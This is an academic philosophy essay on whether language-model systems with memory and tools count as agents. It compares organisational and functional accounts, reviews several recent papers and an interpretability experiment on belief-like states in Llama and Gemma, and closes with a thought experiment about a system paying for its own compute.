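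The whole system of model, memory files and tools is the strongest candidate for an agent because only it combines the goal, the record of progress and the means of acting. Its boundary is still a matter of convenience, since an engineer can swap the model and keep the memory files, or keep the model and replace everything else. An organism's parts are also replaced, but the organism does most of the replacing itself.

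### Why Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents

Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, and Lola Almendros apply that paper's conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry to models like ChatGPT. They grant that language models easily count as agents if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations. For example, a model given a forecast of rain can infer that you should take an umbrella. But they think this view is too generous, because not every output of a system is an action.

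On individuality, they argue that a language model neither makes nor sustains itself. People train it, store it and keep it running, and what it does in use does not change its weights. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks normativity because it is in no danger if it does badly and its standards come from training targets that other people chose. As a symptom of this, they point out that a model can often find an error in its earlier output when asked to look, but doesn't find it unprompted. This symptom has become less reliable, since they also describe newer models that have learned to evaluate their own reasoning, and a system that runs tests can discover its own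 failures. But the argument about danger doesn't depend on the symptom, so more self-checking wouldn't answer it.

They judge language models less severely on interactional asymmetry, concluding that the models fail this condition only in part. A bare model produces nothing until it receives a prompt, and its output then follows from the prompt, the weights and some random draws, which they compare to rolling down a slope. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model can reshape the slope as it goes, and tools and memory let it do so more.

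Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata", machines that can hold up one side of a conversation, and don't consider them trivial. They compare ChatGPT to a library that talks. They distinguish an action, whose purpose belongs to whoever performs it, from an operation, whose purpose comes from outside. A person can write a summary as an action, and a machine can write one as an operation. The machine's text still has the structure of purposeful writing, because the machine learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose. Because so much of modern life depends on written instructions, a machine that talks can easily become one that carries out commands.

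In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They call language-model systems "agentic" because these give an impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far are only organisms. They also say that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of what the model computes. That may be true, but a complete description of a person's nerve cells wouldn't contain those words either. As in Dennett's stockbroker example, a description in terms of beliefs can pick out a pattern that is missing from the detailed description.

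### Do memory and tools change the verdict?

Barandiaran and Almendros list five ways engineers turn language models into supposed agents: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation between several models. They compare the bare model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to keep track of his goals. The comparison also helps their opponents, because Leonard is plainly an agent when he acts on his notes, so keeping memories on paper doesn't rule out agency. Van Duijn and colleagues make a related point with the theory of extended cognition, according to which a notebook that someone reliably consults can be part of that person's thinking. Software that stores and retrieves notes for a model might extend the model in the same way. But Leonard was a living person before he wrote any notes, whereas the model has to get its agency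 from being combined with the software.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for artificial agency that memory and tools would help a system to reach. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, its environment and an adaptive repertoire of things it can do, and must influence these in turn. In the website example, the record of failed repairs shapes the next attempt, which then becomes part of the record. It is less clear that the system's goal changes as well, since the shop owner's request stays the same throughout.

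Memory can also give a system a stable character. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) studied a social network where only AI systems post. Some of them use software called OpenClaw, which places files describing the system's identity near the start of its input in each session. The systems kept distinct voices and preferred topics from one session to the next. But whoever writes those files largely determines the system's character, and editing a file could change that character suddenly.

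The organisational account might allow language models to count as agents, because Barandiaran and his colleagues think that habits, as well as metabolism, can sustain themselves. Suppose a system writes down what worked after every job and reads these notes before the next. A note to test first leads to more successful tests, which lead to more such notes, so the pattern helps to sustain itself.

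This resembles a habit, but it isn't precarious in the same way. A pianist who stops practising gets worse, while the system's notes would be intact after ten years without use. An engineer could make unused notes expire, so that the pattern lasted only as long as the system kept acting on it. On Barandiaran's broader view of autonomy, that might be the beginning of a norm of the system's own. But the notes would expire only because of a rule that somebody else chose and could switch off, while a pianist's skills fade without one.

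### Beliefs and desires stored as sentences

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether artificial systems can have lives that go well or badly. As part of their answer, they argue that some of these systems have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file with a backstory and a growing list of observations. A language model scores the observations for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the inhabitant's day.

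One inhabitant's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This character went round inviting the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence recording an observation plays the role of a belief in this system, and that a sentence recording what the character wants plays the role of a desire. They test the idea against the main theories:

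| Theory | What it takes to have beliefs and desires | Do the Smallville systems have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and think in ways that fit them | Yes |
| Interpretationism, including Davidson and Dennett | Behaviour that makes sense as rational in light of them | Yes |
| Representationalism | Inner states that have content and cause behaviour in the usual ways | Yes |
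| Wide dispositionalism | Tendencies to have certain conscious experiences as well | At most a borderline case, if they aren't conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | States with the roles that psychologists find in human minds | Perhaps not |

If this reading of Davidson is right, his theory and the organisational account rank the cases in opposite orders. Davidson's strict view excluded bacteria and even dogs, because they have no language, but it may include a program that has never been alive. Such a program also seems able to meet his requirement that a reason cause the action. The sentence about the party is part of the text from which the model generates plans, so deleting it should change what the character does.

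One could object that the model is only continuing a story about somebody who wants a party, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. This is a good objection for a model that only writes stories, but it is weaker when a harness carries out the model's plans, detects errors and feeds the results back, because the supposed desire then controls a continuing course of behaviour.

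There is also evidence that a model's behaviour can be inconsistent with what it states. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to use one. A person who gave that definition could normally apply it. If a state supports the right words but doesn't guide the matching behaviour, it has only some of the functions of a belief. People also fail to act on what they know, so this counts more against attributing a particular belief to a model than against attributing any beliefs to it.

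*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes a system's agency with a profile instead of a single yes or no. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and how well it can affect the world directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons. On this approach, connecting a model to a website increases its direct impact but does not necessarily make it more autonomous, while a better memory may improve its planning. Profiles make systems easier to compare, but someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance can accept a system's whole profile and still deny that the system is an agent.

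### An experiment on beliefs inside the model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for something like beliefs inside language models themselves. They were testing for one of the possible signs of consciousness that Butlin and others had proposed. The sign is agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, together with a strong tendency to update those beliefs by monitoring one's own thinking.

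The experiments used two models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. In one task, the model was given a false claim, such as that Fiat made a car that Nissan actually made, and was then asked who made the car. In the other, the model had to work out which of two people or things a pronoun referred to. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

While the model reasoned, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took patterns of internal activity from many layers and many points in the text. They inserted each pattern into a separate run of the same model, with a prompt that led it to describe whatever the pattern represented. If the description mentioned Nissan, they scored the pattern 1 for Nissan, and otherwise 0. The average score measures how strongly that answer is present, and they compared the two answers by subtraction:

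difference = average score for the original answer − average score for the competing answer

If Nissan appeared in 45 per cent of the patterns and Fiat in 15 per cent, the difference would be 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. The median difference on factual questions was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama when the prompt contained no false claim. It fell to −0.35 for Gemma and 0.21 for Llama when the prompt simply asserted the false answer. Attributing the false claim to an encyclopaedia lowered the difference more than attributing it to an anonymous internet post.

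They then tested whether these states affect the answer. They took a pattern that represented the answer the model had not chosen and repeatedly added it to the model's activity during the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this pushed the model's preference in the intended direction:

| Model | Factual question, towards the false answer | Factual question, towards the true answer | Pronoun, towards the implausible reading | Pronoun, towards the plausible reading |
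|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 85.4 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama | 75.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 71.4 |

Chance would give 50 per cent. A success here means that the gap between the model's scores for the two answers moved in the right direction, whether or not the model changed its answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested the models for self-monitoring by showing them 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one of the answers had been present inside the model. The models then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right in 42 to 48 per cent of cases and Llama in 46 to 54 per cent. On pronouns, Gemma was right in 39 to 43 per cent, but Llama's 34 to 35 per cent was not reliably better than guessing. When the researchers strengthened the false answer inside Gemma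 on factual questions, the share of its labels marking that answer as strongly present rose from 17 to 47 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the models have internal states that respond to evidence and influence their output, which supports a functional account of belief. But the study cannot establish that the models are agents, because it treats them as agents from the outset and counts a final answer as an action. It also didn't involve tools or tasks with many steps. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the models use any self-monitoring to update their beliefs, and that their method covers only beliefs that words can express. According to van Duijn and colleagues, there is little comparable evidence about the inner workings of language models in a harness.

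### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for what they produce. In his view, responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, which means that its thoughts must mean something to it and it must be able to regard what it does as its own. Someone who promises to return a book understands that they have bound themselves and can later admit that they failed, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned.

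Keshet denies that the random draw at the end of each step amounts to a choice. Suppose that a model gives the next word a probability of 0.6 of being "repair", 0.3 of being "restart" and 0.1 of being "delete". Engineers can adjust these odds with a setting called the temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "repair" becomes

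0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.78

while "restart" falls to about 0.20 and "delete" to about 0.02. Engineers can also have the program always take the most probable word, which removes the randomness. Nobody would think that turning down this setting made a system more or less responsible. Keshet is therefore right that randomness isn't authorship, a point that also tells against the Nobles' view that agency depends on harnessing chance.

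But this shows only that the random draw isn't a choice, and the system may still make choices elsewhere. A bacterium's tumbles are random too, and the case for its agency rests on how the cell changes their frequency. The case for a language model's agency similarly rests on what shapes the probabilities. In the website example, these influences include the owner's request, the error messages and the results of earlier repairs.

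Keshet replies that models don't recognise reasons as reasons, because training makes them predict text rather than grasp meaning. He says models don't sample their own outputs during training. This is true of the first stage, but at later stages many models generate their own replies or chains of reasoning and are rewarded for the better ones. This later training brings them closer to the learning from consequences that Butlin requires of an agent, especially if it includes long tasks with tools. Keshet's description of training is therefore incomplete, although this doesn't show that models understand anything.

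He also draws on Searle's Chinese room and on Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Tools weaken Harnad's argument a little. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a system that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete", although most of that feedback arrives as more text. Barandiaran and Almendros question how far we can trust intuitions about the Chinese room. They estimate that a person would need about 500 million years to do by hand the arithmetic behind GPT-3's summary of a short essay. We may be poor judges of what a process that large could amount to, but its size isn't evidence that it understands anything.

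Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough for a system's states to mean anything to it. Most functionalists would agree, since they also require the right internal organisation. But they would dispute his further claim that the states of a system with the right organisation could still mean nothing to it. He does not say what besides organisation would give those states meaning.

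Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, his conclusion covers only part of agency. Nobody holds a bear responsible for taking food from a campsite, but the bear is still acting. His conditions would show that the bear isn't responsible without showing that it isn't an agent, and the same may be true of a language model.

### Goals that other people set

The example of the bear comes from Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue more broadly that current AI systems have neither basic agency, which they attribute to bacteria, nor the autonomous agency of a mature person.

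Formosa and colleagues say that basic agency requires a system to interact with its environment, act without constant direction and adapt through experience. They argue that current systems pursue objectives that people set in advance and can't go beyond their training. ChatGPT, for example, responds to prompts without learning from what happens. This fairly describes a bare model with frozen weights, but a system with a harness can change its approach within a task, and with a memory it can apply what it learned to the next one. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the system still works towards an objective that people set. But a bacterium didn't choose its objective either, so they also need the organisational account's point that the bacterium's survival depends on pursuing its objective.

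Formosa and colleagues argue that autonomous agency requires self-directed goals, genuine choice and the ability to reflect critically on one's values. They borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has choices, but too few to direct his own life. They also compare AI systems to people brought up under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and that they can't revise.

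These comparisons support the claim that language models lack full autonomy, but they don't show that the models lack agency, because the man in the pit acts when he drinks, and people raised under oppression act every day. Formosa and colleagues don't think the obstacle is permanent. They allow that a future system might have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious.

### Electricity, repairs and money

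Language-model systems use a great deal of energy. Suppose that a long task keeps eight chips busy for ten hours and that each chip draws 700 watts:

8 × 0.7 kW × 10 h = 56 kWh

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day gets about 2.8 kWh from food, so the task would use as much energy as 20 days of meals. But power companies supply the electricity, and technicians replace failed chips.

On the organisational account, this counts heavily against the system being an agent, because none of the 56 kWh goes into rebuilding a chip, and the chips' work for the shop owner doesn't help keep them in existence. Depending on others for energy isn't the problem, since a hospital patient on a drip does too.

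These facts hardly matter on functional accounts, where energy is relevant only because the computation stops without it. If the data centre switched from the grid to a diesel generator mid-task, the system would still have the same goal, record of failed repairs and next step.

Suppose the system earns money by repairing websites and uses it to rent the computers it runs on. If it costs 6 pounds an hour to run and has 300 pounds left, it has 50 hours to find another customer. It would be obtaining energy through its own activity, though indirectly, much as most people get their food by earning money and buying it. It could also budget by turning down work that pays less than it costs to do.

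A functionalist would see some evidence of planning in this, but no new kind of state, because a system funded by a rich patron could plan equally well.

The change is larger for the organisational account, because the system's continued activity would depend on how well it did. When the shop owner paid a company for the system, the company ran it regardless of its performance. If the system also hired technicians and bought replacement chips, its work would help to maintain its own hardware, but other people and factories would do all the maintaining. A person's body continually rebuilds its own cells, even if the person sometimes pays a dentist for a crown. The earning system would be more like a company, which also lasts by paying others to supply and repair its parts, and whose status as an agent is disputed.

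The consequences of running out of money also matter. If someone could reload the weights and memory files a year later, the system would only have been interrupted. But if the hosting company deleted every copy, the system would have something real to lose, like the robot whose memory is wiped when its power fails. A defender of the organisational account would still have to decide whether paying for one's parts can count as producing them.
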